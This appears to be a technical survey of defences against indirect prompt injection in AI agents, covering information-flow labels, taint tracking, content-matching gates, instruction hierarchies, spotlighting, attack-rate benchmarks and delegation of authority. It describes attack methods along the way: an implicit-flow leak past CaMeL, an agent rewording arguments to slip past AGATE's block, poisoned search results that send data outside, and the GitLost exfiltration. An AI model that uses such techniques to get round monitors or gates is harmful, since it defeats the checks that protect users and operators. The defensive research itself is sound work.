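*Noninterference* is the stronger property. For secrecy, it requires that changing the secret inputs has no effect on what the public can see. For integrity, it requires that changing the untrusted inputs has no effect on anything that counts as trusted. If payments must be trusted, the wording of the email must not affect a payment in any way, including whether the assistant makes it.

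Costa and colleagues consider this too restrictive for an agent, because in their setting it would essentially forbid using any tool that may write somewhere public after any tool that may have read a secret. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, nevertheless prove that a version of it holds for every program in the LLMbda calculus, a small language they designed for agents. The language has commands for prompting a model, running the code it returns, and splitting off or clearing a conversation. Every value carries a label.

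Part of their motivation is that taint tracking can fail on the branch a program doesn't take. They show the failure in CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program to carry out the user's task and an interpreter tracks labels while running it. The trick itself dates from the 1970s. An attacker wants to learn whether an account balance is above some threshold, using two variables, A and B, that both start out true and public:

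1. If the balance is above the threshold, set A to false.
2. If A is true, set B to false.
3. If B is true, send the attacker an email.

With a high balance, the first step makes A false and secret. The program then skips the assignment in the second step, so the tracker never marks B as secret. B stays true and public, and the email goes out. With a low balance, A stays true, B becomes false, and no email goes out. Either way, the attacker learns whether the balance is high, even though the third step tests only a variable that the tracker treats as public.

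The LLMbda calculus prevents this with a *program-counter label*, which is the join of the labels on everything that has influenced the program's current position. If a branch depends on a secret, the interpreter stops any run that tries to add a message to a public conversation inside that branch. When a model returns code, the interpreter runs it under the label of the conversation that produced it, so an attacker can't get around the labels by persuading the model to write clever code.

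The theorem has to allow for chance, since models don't always give the same response, and for runs that never finish. Take an observer who sees only values at or below some label m, and two starting points that look the same to that observer. Noninterference would require the probabilities of everything the observer might see to be equal. Garby and colleagues prove that they are *compatible*, which means that a single distribution, with a total probability of at most 1, could lie at or above both. For programs that always finish, this is full noninterference. For the rest, the gap between the two distributions satisfies

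Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

where d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that each run fails to finish. If one version of an email makes the assistant stop in 10% of runs and another version never does, what the observer sees can differ by at most 5%. An attacker can therefore still halt a run, and may learn something from the halt. Repeating the attempt would reveal more, so it matters that an agent's retries also happen inside the tracked program. In CaMeL they happen outside it.

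A finance assistant can't rely on this guarantee alone, because some of its tasks require interference. If an employee asks it to pay a contractor using the bank details on the contractor's website, untrusted content must affect the payment. The calculus has a command for this, `endorse`, which lets a trusted party deliberately raise a value's integrity label. After an endorsement, the theorem no longer protects the integrity of payments, but it still protects secrets.

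Garby and colleagues built an agent in the language and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent's model writes its program, including any endorsements, before it receives outside data. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Without attacks, the agent completed 36, 36 and 31 of 48 runs. The researchers also tested two of the models without endorsement, and completed runs fell from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26. No attack on those two models succeeded with or without endorsement. With only 16 tasks, each repeated three times, the confidence intervals are about 20 percentage points either way, so the true drop in completed runs could be much larger or close to zero. The proof guarantees that the interpreter applies each endorsement correctly, but it doesn't cover whether a model should decide that a website may name the account.

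### Label creep

*Label creep* is the tendency of labels to spread until almost everything has the most restrictive one. This happens quickly with the finance assistant. Once it has saved a single note from an outside email, and the host program loads the notes into every session, no later payment can be fully trusted. The company would then have to send every payment to an employee for approval, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who are constantly asked for confirmation become tired and open to manipulation.

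One way to reduce creep is to keep untrusted results out of the model's context, as the full FIDES system from the same paper does by hiding them in variables. Another is to let them in and better estimate what influenced each output. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced the model's response, discards the others, and has the model produce a new response from the messages that remain. The new response's label is the join of only those messages' labels.

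Producing the response again matters because if the method only estimated that an email had no effect and dropped its label, a wrong estimate would let the email's influence through under a trusted label. With the second query, the text comes from a model that didn't have the email in its context. The email could still affect which messages are kept, since that choice depended on the full context. For the supplier payment, the method should give the right results. The account number appears only in the note, so a response produced without the note couldn't contain it, and the payment stays untrusted. When the assistant pays a different supplier, the note is irrelevant, and the payment can be trusted again.

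### Tracking through paraphrase and memory

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which looks for evidence of influence after the agent has finished. It records every tool call and memory operation in a graph. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores a list of its sources with it and recovers that list when a later session loads the content. In the supplier case, the graph would connect the payment to the email from three weeks before.

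A connection in the graph shows only that the content could have influenced the action. For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint then tests for actual influence in up to five ways, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. It adds a unique random string to the source content, where it can, and checks whether the string appears in the call.
2. It measures how much wording the call shares with the source.
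3. It compares their meaning, using numerical representations of the two texts.
4. It repeats that comparison with small pieces of the source, in case one hostile sentence sits in a long page.
5. If none of these finds anything, it shows a model the history with the source replaced by neutral text, and has it predict whether the agent would still make the call.

The fifth test targets implicit flows. In one of the paper's examples, a poisoned search result contains a notice that agents must submit all results to an outside address. The agent sends its research there, and what it sends need not contain any text from the search result. The test relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done, along with the model's self-reported confidence.

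No existing benchmark labelled this kind of flow, so the researchers wrote one with 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is meant to reach or influence a sensitive call. They ran each scenario five times and decided the result by majority vote.

| | Flows found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.921 | 0.935 |
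| FIDES, used as a detector | 108 | 106 | 0.505 | 0.540 |

The false alarms in the FIDES row are consistent with label creep. FIDES treated any path from a source to a sensitive call as strong evidence of a flow, so it flagged many runs in which the content had made no difference. The 92 missed flows are harder to explain, because a tracker that follows the join rule flags everything after an untrusted input and should miss very little within a single session. FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the 92 misses. This looks more like a problem with how the researchers connected FIDES to those frameworks than a fault in taint tracking. The researchers also raised the threshold for similarity of meaning from 0.60 to 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If those policies belonged to the harmless scenarios, the higher threshold helped NeuroTaint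 avoid false alarms.

In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, repeated paraphrasing or time in memory had made the content less similar to its source. The other three were implicit flows that the prediction test failed to detect. Most false alarms were calls that covered the same topic as an untrusted source or contained facts the model already knew. Recall fell to 0.547 when the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini with Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent's model. Stronger models often refused to make the sensitive call, but the benchmark still counted those scenarios as flows, so the recall figure treats these refusals as misses along with the flows that NeuroTaint failed to detect.

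This error rate may be tolerable in an audit, but it would be more serious at a gate, where 13 missed flows in 200 would mean 13 actions approved with the wrong label. An attacker could also learn to write text that causes these misses. NeuroTaint works on finished runs, so it would explain the supplier payment but not stop it.

### Matching registered content at the boundary

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose *AGATE*, a check that runs before the action and doesn't use a model. AGATE splits the text the agent reads into overlapping windows of 12 characters and stores a fingerprint of each one in a register, with its source and channel. The register also lists exact values and file paths. When the agent proposes an action that would cross a protected boundary, such as sending data outside the company, AGATE compares the parts of the call that carry data with the register. If it finds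 a match, the operator's policy for that source and destination determines whether the action may go ahead.

Reading an email therefore has no effect on later actions unless they contain some of its text. A payment to another supplier would still go through with the fraudulent email in the context, but a payment with the fraudster's account number would match the email's text.

AGATE still blocked a good deal of ordinary work. It refused at least once in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, with eight refusals in all. Five came from legitimate reuse of content, which makes up most file processing. Two came from files that only shared a name, and one correctly applied a rule that the operator had set. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent finished the tasks anyway. An earlier version also searched the descriptions that agents attach to their commands, which often repeat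 something the agent has just read. Restricting the search to the fields that carry data removed four false refusals.

Rewording defeats the content-matching check. In one scenario, an agent had to clean up a mailbox and could permanently delete messages only if it had standing permission. A file in its memory contained a forged permission. AGATE refused the first attempt because of a content match. The agent then reworded the arguments and tried again, and this call reached the simulated deletion tool. AGATE also separately checks which tools the agent may use, but content matching failed here without any further action by the attacker.

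Matching compares characters, so it can't detect the email that asks for the second account in the register, because every digit comes from a trusted source. It may also miss older text, because the implementation keeps at most 20,000 windows and discards the oldest first. Each registered item can take up to 512 windows, so about forty long documents could fill that part of the register. Three weeks of ordinary company mail might push out the windows from the supplier's email before anyone paid the invoice, leaving only the list of exact values, which has its own limit. The design includes a fairer way to share space between sources and a step that decodes text in common encodings before matching, but the published tests don't show either in use.

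## Whether models respect source tags they can read

A company could show the tag to the model instead of using tracking code. The host program would add a line such as "Source: company mailbox, sender not authenticated" above the supplier's email, and the developer's instructions would explain how much weight to give each kind of source. The model then does the gate's job. This is easy to build and needs no join rule, but it works only if the model gives each tag the weight the company intended.

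### Ranking the sources of instructions

An *instruction hierarchy* ranks the messages in a conversation, and training teaches the model to obey the higher-ranked one when two conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed ranking the developer's system message first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output, and tool results.

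A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones. Wallace and colleagues call such instructions aligned. For example, if a user asks a car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish, the model should comply because the request fits the developer's purpose. Misaligned instructions oppose the higher-ranked ones or are unrelated to them. The model should ignore these, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

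The researchers used different training methods for aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, a model split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts. The researchers placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text. A second model wrote injections for web search results, and the researchers treated every instruction in those results as misaligned.

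With this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which were not in the training data, improved by more than 30%. The trained model also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the idea to five levels and compares the hierarchy to a lattice in which tool results may not "write up" to the platform's safety rules. The term comes from the Biba model, whose rule blocks forbidden writes, but training only makes them less likely.

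A trained hierarchy also makes a wrong tag more dangerous. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that models learn to give content in a privileged role more influence, partly because they are deliberately trained to and partly because most of their training conversations follow that pattern. If the host program loads the finance assistant's notes into a user message, the fraudster's account number gets the user's level of authority.

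Even with correct ranks, the hierarchy doesn't cover the supplier's email very well, because the email contains only a fact. The model is trained to ignore instructions in tool results but still use the facts, since an agent that looks up a basketball score has to report the score.

### Marking untrusted text

*Spotlighting* changes how untrusted text looks so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, described three versions at Microsoft:

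- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces the spaces between words with a special character.
- Encoding converts the text to a format such as base64, which a capable model can read directly.

In each version, the system message explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. The researchers tested the versions on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a simple instruction to drop the task and reply with one keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters cut the attack's success rate from about 60% to about 30%. Datamarking cut it to 3.1% when the model summarised documents, and encoding cut it to 0.0%. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommended it only for stronger models. They advised against delimiters because better versions were just as easy to build, and they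 warned that an attacker who learned the symbols could insert them too.

*RAISED* (2026) still uses delimiters as a baseline for AgentDojo, alongside "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's task after every tool result. Neither method needs extra training.

Spotlighting may work by disrupting attack phrases rather than by informing the model about sources. Google tried a version on Gemini that inserted a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack, and it would probably be weaker in some languages. If that is right, spotlighting would do little against the supplier's email, which has no trigger phrase.

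### Attack rates in 2026

Laboratories now train their models against much stronger attacks than these. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learns to find injections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the defending model's success rate against GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The lower figure matches the 3.77% attack success rate that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore let through about one attack in 480, compared with one in 27 for Sol. On tests of the instruction hierarchy, where the attacker is the user, Astra defended successfully in 99.99% of cases.

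Many of the other published figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, which grew out of a public competition. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attacker controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a file, and knew the conversation so far and the exact action to bring about. In nearly every scenario, the attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

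The table gives results for newer models. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's system cards, as reported in VentureBeat's articles on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Schneier also quotes the lower of the two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher figure and the one for Astra come from OpenAI's card. The last two rows come from Gray Swan's tracker, as reported in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

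| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
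| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, reported by Anthropic | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, reported by OpenAI | 15 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

Attack success rates are clearly falling. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 scenarios on Anthropic's browser test, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. But the rows aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in one company's report and 27.0% in the other's, so the attacks or the settings must differ, and that may partly explain the gap between Opus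 5 and Astra. The same model can also be safe in one setting and easy to hijack in another, as Opus 4.6 was. The safeguards around Opus 4.8 account for far more of its browser results than the model itself does.

The choice of attacker matters at least as much. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers know less about the agent. OpenAI then ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition, and GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Models may also be more careful when they recognise a test, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI saw more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

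### An audit of how models use source tags

In the supplier payment case, two sources give different answers to the same question, and only one has the authority to settle it. This differs from the problem studied in injection tests, which plant an instruction and count harmful actions. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of conflict directly.

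The researchers wrote 250 tasks and adapted 200 from two existing benchmarks. In each of the 450 tasks, an agent must choose its next action given eight removable pieces of context, such as the user's request, a trusted lookup, an old memory or an outsider's note. The researchers audit three decisions per task: which tool to call and what to put in two of its arguments.

Each piece of context gets a separate label for each decision. A piece is valid if its source has authority over that decision and it supports the correct answer. It is invalid if its source lacks authority and it offers a competing answer. Most of the rest is neutral. For example, an out-of-date email address is neutral for the decision to call the email tool but invalid for the choice of recipient.

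The main test starts from a context with no invalid pieces and adds one statement, marked either as trusted and current or as untrusted and external. The statement's wording and position stay the same, and so does a written rule about which sources count. Some statements support the correct answer, and others compete with it. Liao and colleagues ran 6,750 such pairs for each kind of statement, across five open-weight models:

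| | Supporting statement | Competing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Action differs between trusted and untrusted versions | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Wrong action, statement marked trusted | 5.7% | 12.2% |
| Wrong action, statement marked untrusted | 6.0% | 9.5% |

The marker changed the action in 5.4% of cases. When the marker on a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of actions went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. So the models do respond to the tag, and on average the change improved their actions.

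The models don't fully use the source tag, though. If they did, a statement labeled untrusted would not affect their choices. They chose wrongly 6.7% of the time without any added statement, and 9.5% of the time when the prompt included a competing statement explicitly labeled untrusted. The error rate rose in four of the five models.

Most of the leftover influence never shows up in the action. To measure it, Liao and colleagues calculated how strongly a model favours the correct answer y after a prompt P:

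v(P) = Σₜ [log qₜ − log(1 − qₜ)]

Here qₜ is the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of y, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A competing statement lowered this score by 2.08 on average when marked trusted and by 1.10 when marked untrusted, so the untrusted tag removed roughly half of the effect.

### Correct actions that depend on the wrong source

Suppose the finance assistant has both the supplier register and the fraudster's email in its context, and it pays the account in the register. An ordinary benchmark would score this as a success. But the email may have brought the model close to paying the fraudster's account, and if the register lookup failed, the model might use the account number in the email because it had no other.

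Liao and colleagues tested for this by comparing three versions of a prompt. The full version contains everything, the mixed version leaves out one valid piece of information, and the clean version leaves out that piece and all the invalid ones. In one task, the user has authorised two bags for a flight, but an old stored preference is for four. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered two with the full prompt. It answered four with the mixed prompt, which left out the user's authorisation, and two again with the clean prompt, which also left out the old preference.

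Models were right with the full prompt, wrong with the mixed one and right with the clean one in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four models, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 4.1%. This pattern is good evidence that a model can answer correctly even when the prompt contains unauthorised content that could still change its answer. It doesn't show that removing such content makes agents more accurate overall, because a prompt with a valid piece missing may no longer determine the answer, and a correct reply can be luck. In a further test with a minimal prompt, Qwen3-4B was wrong 27.4% of the time with the invalid pieces present and 27.3% without them, so those pieces made about as many answers wrong as they corrected.

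The researchers also scored all 256 subsets of the eight pieces, in search of pieces that matter only in combination. The joint effect of two pieces a and b is

I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅)

where v(∅) is the score with no context pieces at all. Averaged over incomplete contexts, combinations with an invalid piece carried somewhat more of this joint effect than chance would predict. The excess vanished near the complete prompt, and it reversed when the researchers compared invalid pieces with others that played the same competing role. The extra joint effect may therefore come from disagreement between pieces rather than from a lack of authority.

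### What a written rule changes

Liao and colleagues repeated the main test without the written rule to measure how much it helped. With an untrusted competing statement in the prompt, the models chose wrongly 14.9% of the time without the rule and 9.5% with it. Nearly all of the gain came from Mistral, whose error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, and Llama, whose error rate fell from 13.7% to 7.4%. The two Qwen models improved slightly, and DeepSeek did not improve.

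The rule also reduced errors when the competing statement was trusted, from 15.9% to 12.2%. The marker changed the action about as often without the rule (5.1%) as with it (5.4%). So the rule seems to have made the models less easily influenced by competing statements in general, and only slightly better at distinguishing between sources. It adds only one paragraph to the prompt, so a company should include it, but should first measure the effect on its own model.

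All these rates come from tasks that deliberately mix authorised and unauthorised content, so they don't estimate how often deployed agents go wrong. The models had between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and the strongest closed models might do much better. (Open models were generally more vulnerable on Gray Swan's tracker, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%.) The marker was a phrase in the prompt rather than a message role or tool channel, the signals providers train on. On the other hand, nobody tuned the competing statements to fool the models, as an attacker would.

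The labels are uncertain too. Three outside annotators relabelled a sample of 300 decisions and gave the same label to a piece of context in 67% of cases. Their consensus matched the researchers' labels 79% of the time. This uncertainty affects gates as well as the audit, because whoever writes a gate's rules will have to make the same judgements about which source may determine which decision.

### Relying on the model or on code

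The best argument for relying on the model is that it can interpret what it reads. The join rule would block a payment because of an unrelated email, but a model can recognise that the email is unrelated. It can also recognise a paraphrase that defeats character matching, and follow harmless instructions in a document the user asked it to work through. Wallace and colleagues considered training their model never to follow instructions in lower-ranked text, but rejected the idea because it would have made the model much less useful. The model also keeps improving at no cost to the company that uses it.

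The trouble is that an attacker who can send email can keep sending it. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A single attack attempt on Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time. The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, gives 3% for 15 attempts, not far from the measured 2.0%, and 86% for 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because in some scenarios the attacker fails however often they try. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical interface, the formula predicts near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6%. So 86% is probably too high for Opus 5. But a company can't determine the true figure from a 15-attempt test, and an attacker who learns from each failure would do better than one who repeats the same kind of attack. Anthropic called prompt injection "far from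 a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, when Opus 4.5 was its most robust model. Attack success rates on its models have fallen a long way since then, but they come with no guarantee.

Enforcement in code can guarantee that an agent follows a policy. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), an agent acts by writing programs, and a type checker rejects any program that could break the policy. If the policy requires every account number to come from the supplier register, the agent can't pay any other account, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to try. The guarantee covers only what the policy says, so if the policy is badly chosen, the type checker will enforce the wrong rules.

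The choice between them should depend on how much harm a single failure would do. An assistant that picks which articles to summarise can reasonably rely on a well-trained model and a clear rule in the prompt. For an irreversible payment, even a 0.2% failure rate is too high if anyone can attempt an attack. The two also work together. A model that ignores most injections makes fewer bad tool calls, so the code behind it aborts fewer tasks. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting and has also developed FIDES, the information-flow system by Costa and colleagues.

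## Source authority and how it is passed on

To block the fraudulent payment without blocking honest ones, a gate needs rules about who may decide what. A single grade such as "trusted" is too crude, because a supplier may state the amount on its own invoice but may not approve the payment.

### Authority over a particular decision

Since authority always concerns a particular decision, a policy can list it as pairs (s, d), each meaning that source s may determine decision d. The finance assistant's list might look like this:

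| Decision | Who may determine it |
|---|---|
| Which invoice to pay | Any member of the finance team |
| Amount | The supplier, up to the value of the purchase order |
| Account number | The two employees who keep the supplier records |
| Approval of the payment | The finance manager |

The finance manager outranks the records staff but has no authority over account numbers. If an email from the manager's real address gave a new account number, the gate should reject the number. This is useful because fraudsters often impersonate managers.

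A simple ranking of sources can't express this table, because the supplier would have to rank above the manager for amounts and below the manager for approvals. Labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of content work better, because a gate can check each name against the decision.

### Roots and delegation

Every authority chain starts at a root. For a personal assistant the root is the user, and for the finance assistant it is the company, which gives each employee part of its authority. The gate traces the chain from a source back to the root and refuses the action if a link is missing.

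Sources can pass on only the authority they have. A manager who may approve payments up to £5,000 can let a deputy approve payments up to £1,000, but not up to £10,000. DelegateGuard applies this rule to agents that hand work to other agents, and Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, states it formally. An agent's scope S has four parts: the resources R it may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it may not perform in one session. Two scopes combine as follows:

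S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each new agent gets only the permissions allowed by both its parent's scope and its own role's scope, and it is bound by the prohibitions in either. Code outside the models calculates the resulting scope. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one agent to the next. The chain of agents also has a budget for damage. The proof requires each agent to inherit the amount of this budget its parent has already used, since otherwise an agent could get a fresh budget by delegating.

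To test the design, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as if the attacker controlled the model completely. On AgentDojo, attacks that send data or money to an outsider had succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, and the design stopped all of them. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions and by 13.9 points when nobody could. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, 60.4% of the attacks that do harm with a single action still got through, because those actions were within the agent's scope and the design doesn't check their arguments. The fraudulent supplier payment would get through for the same reason.

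### What agent software provides

Much of the software that developers use to build agents leaves delegation to the developer. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, compared four widely used systems with eight requirements:

- Every grant traces back to a person.
- A grant can only narrow as agents pass it on.
- A credential works only for the agent that received it.
- Credentials expire quickly.
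- The system replaces its keys regularly.
- Revocation takes effect promptly all along the chain.
- A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain.
- Code outside the model makes the decision.

Dantuluri and Sundi found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, met one and partly met five, but it had no rule for narrowing a grant passed between agents. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so this is a gap for developers to fill rather than a bug. The evidence is fairly thin, because Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model, and judged the others from their code or specification. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product that fills the gap.

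Their own solution is a broker, a program that checks every tool call and issues a new, narrower token each time one agent delegates to another. In simulations, a hijacked subagent could reach an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 actions with the broker. Without it, the subagent could reach all of them, because the simulation was set up so that every agent shared one credential that permitted everything.

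Revoking a token also invalidates the tokens made from it, as in DelegateGuard. Dantuluri and Sundi also examined nine existing standards and judged that none fully supports revocation.

Revoking a source's authority is harder when its content may already have settled some decisions. If one of the records employees leaves the company, the gate should reject any new entries under her name, but her old ones normally remain valid. If someone stole her password in March, every entry under her name since then is in doubt. A revocation therefore needs a date as well as a name, and the gate can apply it only if provenance tags record when the source wrote each piece of content.

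### Endorsement and the Clark–Wilson model

Delegation gives authority to a source in advance, whereas an endorsement applies to one piece of content. When a supplier changes banks, even a genuine notice of the new account number needs an endorsement, because the supplier has no authority over the account number in the company's records.

David Clark and David Wilson set out rules for this in a 1987 paper that compared commercial and military security. Their model divides data into constrained items, such as the supplier register, which must always be valid, and unconstrained items, which are whatever comes in from outside, including email. Only a *transformation procedure* may change a constrained item, and someone must first certify that the procedure keeps the data valid. A procedure that takes in unconstrained data must either convert every possible value into a valid constrained item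 or reject it.

The system also keeps a list of which users may run which procedures on which data. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, and each procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did.

A certified procedure for the supplier's email might go like this:

1. An employee enters the new account number as a request, which leaves the register unchanged.
2. Another employee telephones the supplier, using the number already in the register and not the one in the email.
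3. If the supplier confirms the change, the procedure updates the register and logs both employees' names. Otherwise it rejects the request.

The procedure then gives the new number its authority, and the wording of the email no longer matters. The number could still be wrong, for instance if a dishonest employee of the supplier answers the telephone.

A language model that reads the email and decides whether it looks genuine couldn't serve as the procedure, because nobody can certify how the model would handle every possible email. The model could still fill in the request form. The `endorse` command in the LLMbda calculus is a harder case. In the agent that Garby and colleagues tested, the model writes its own endorsements before it sees any outside data, so outsiders can't influence them. But Clark and Wilson would require someone to certify the program before it runs, and nobody does.

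### GitHub's integrity filtering

GitHub, which hosts software projects, uses endorsement in a working product. Its Agentic Workflows let a project run agents for jobs such as sorting bug reports or reviewing code. On a public project, strangers can post text that these agents may read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, describes a filter that removes text from untrusted sources before it reaches the agent. The filter grades each item by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it:

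| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests (accepted proposals to change the code) and commits on the main branch |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in a private project |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Content from people with no history or association with the project |
| Blocked | Content from accounts the project has blocked |

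Each workflow sets a minimum level. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for agents that review code, "approved" for agents that write documentation, and "unapproved" for agents that sort incoming reports. The "unapproved" level hides bug reports written by people with no previous association with the project, and some of those reports may be useful.

A program called a guard assigns the labels. The GitHub guard, for example, applies the rule that a collaborator's review comment counts as approved. It expresses the result as tags, and a small reference monitor checks whether the item has every tag that the agent requires. The monitor compares the tags as plain strings, without interpreting them. To connect another source, such as the issue tracker Jira, developers would write a new guard without changing the monitor.

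Maintainers can also change the level of a single item. GitHub Next gives the order in which the changes apply:

1. The author's relationship to the project sets the starting level.
2. If the author is on the project's list of trusted users or bots, the item rises to approved.
3. If the item has one of the project's approval labels, it rises to approved.
4. If a qualified maintainer has endorsed the item with a reaction such as a thumbs-up, it rises to approved.
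5. If a qualified maintainer has disapproved of it with a reaction such as a thumbs-down, its level drops to a set maximum, normally none.
6. If the project has blocked the author, the agent never sees the item.

With b as the starting level, any of steps 2 to 4 raises the item to max(b, approved). A disapproval then limits the result to min(max(b, approved), c), where c is the set maximum. For a workflow with a minimum of approved, this gives:

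| Item | Final level | Visible to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's bug report | None | No |
| The same report with a maintainer's thumbs-up | Approved | Yes |
| The same report with a thumbs-up and another maintainer's thumbs-down | None | No |
| A collaborator's comment | Approved | Yes |
| A blocked collaborator's comment | Blocked | No |

A project can set a higher minimum for a code review than for sorting reports, so authority depends partly on the decision. Within one workflow, though, everything that passes the filter may influence anything the agent does. A maintainer may also approve a bug report with a thumbs-up only to confirm that the bug is real, but the agent will then see every sentence in it.

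In GitHub's documentation from May 2026, a reaction counts only if the person reacting has a high enough level, but an approval label counts whenever it is present. GitHub Next's sample configuration uses "triaged" as an approval label. If an agent that sorts reports could add this label, an attacker who manipulated the agent into adding it would raise their own report to approved. A project should therefore not let any agent that reads unapproved content add approval labels.

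GitHub Next acknowledges that a compromised maintainer's account defeats the filter. The attacker's comments would count as approved, because the whole scheme depends on maintainers. The project can block the account once it notices, which hides everything the account has posted. But even a block has a gap. A workflow may run setup steps before the agent starts, and the filter for those steps applies the minimum level without the list of blocked users. A setup step could therefore still fetch the attacker's comments and leave them in a file for the agent to read. (GitHub also has other defences. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a firewall and checks on everything an agent tries to write.)

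The filter protects only integrity. GitHub Next says that the system tracks secrecy labels but doesn't yet enforce them, so it can't stop an agent from copying a private project's data into a public one. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a vendor's guide, reports that Noma Security disclosed an attack of this kind, called GitLost, in July 2026. In that attack, a public issue manipulated an agent that could read other projects, including private ones, and post public comments.

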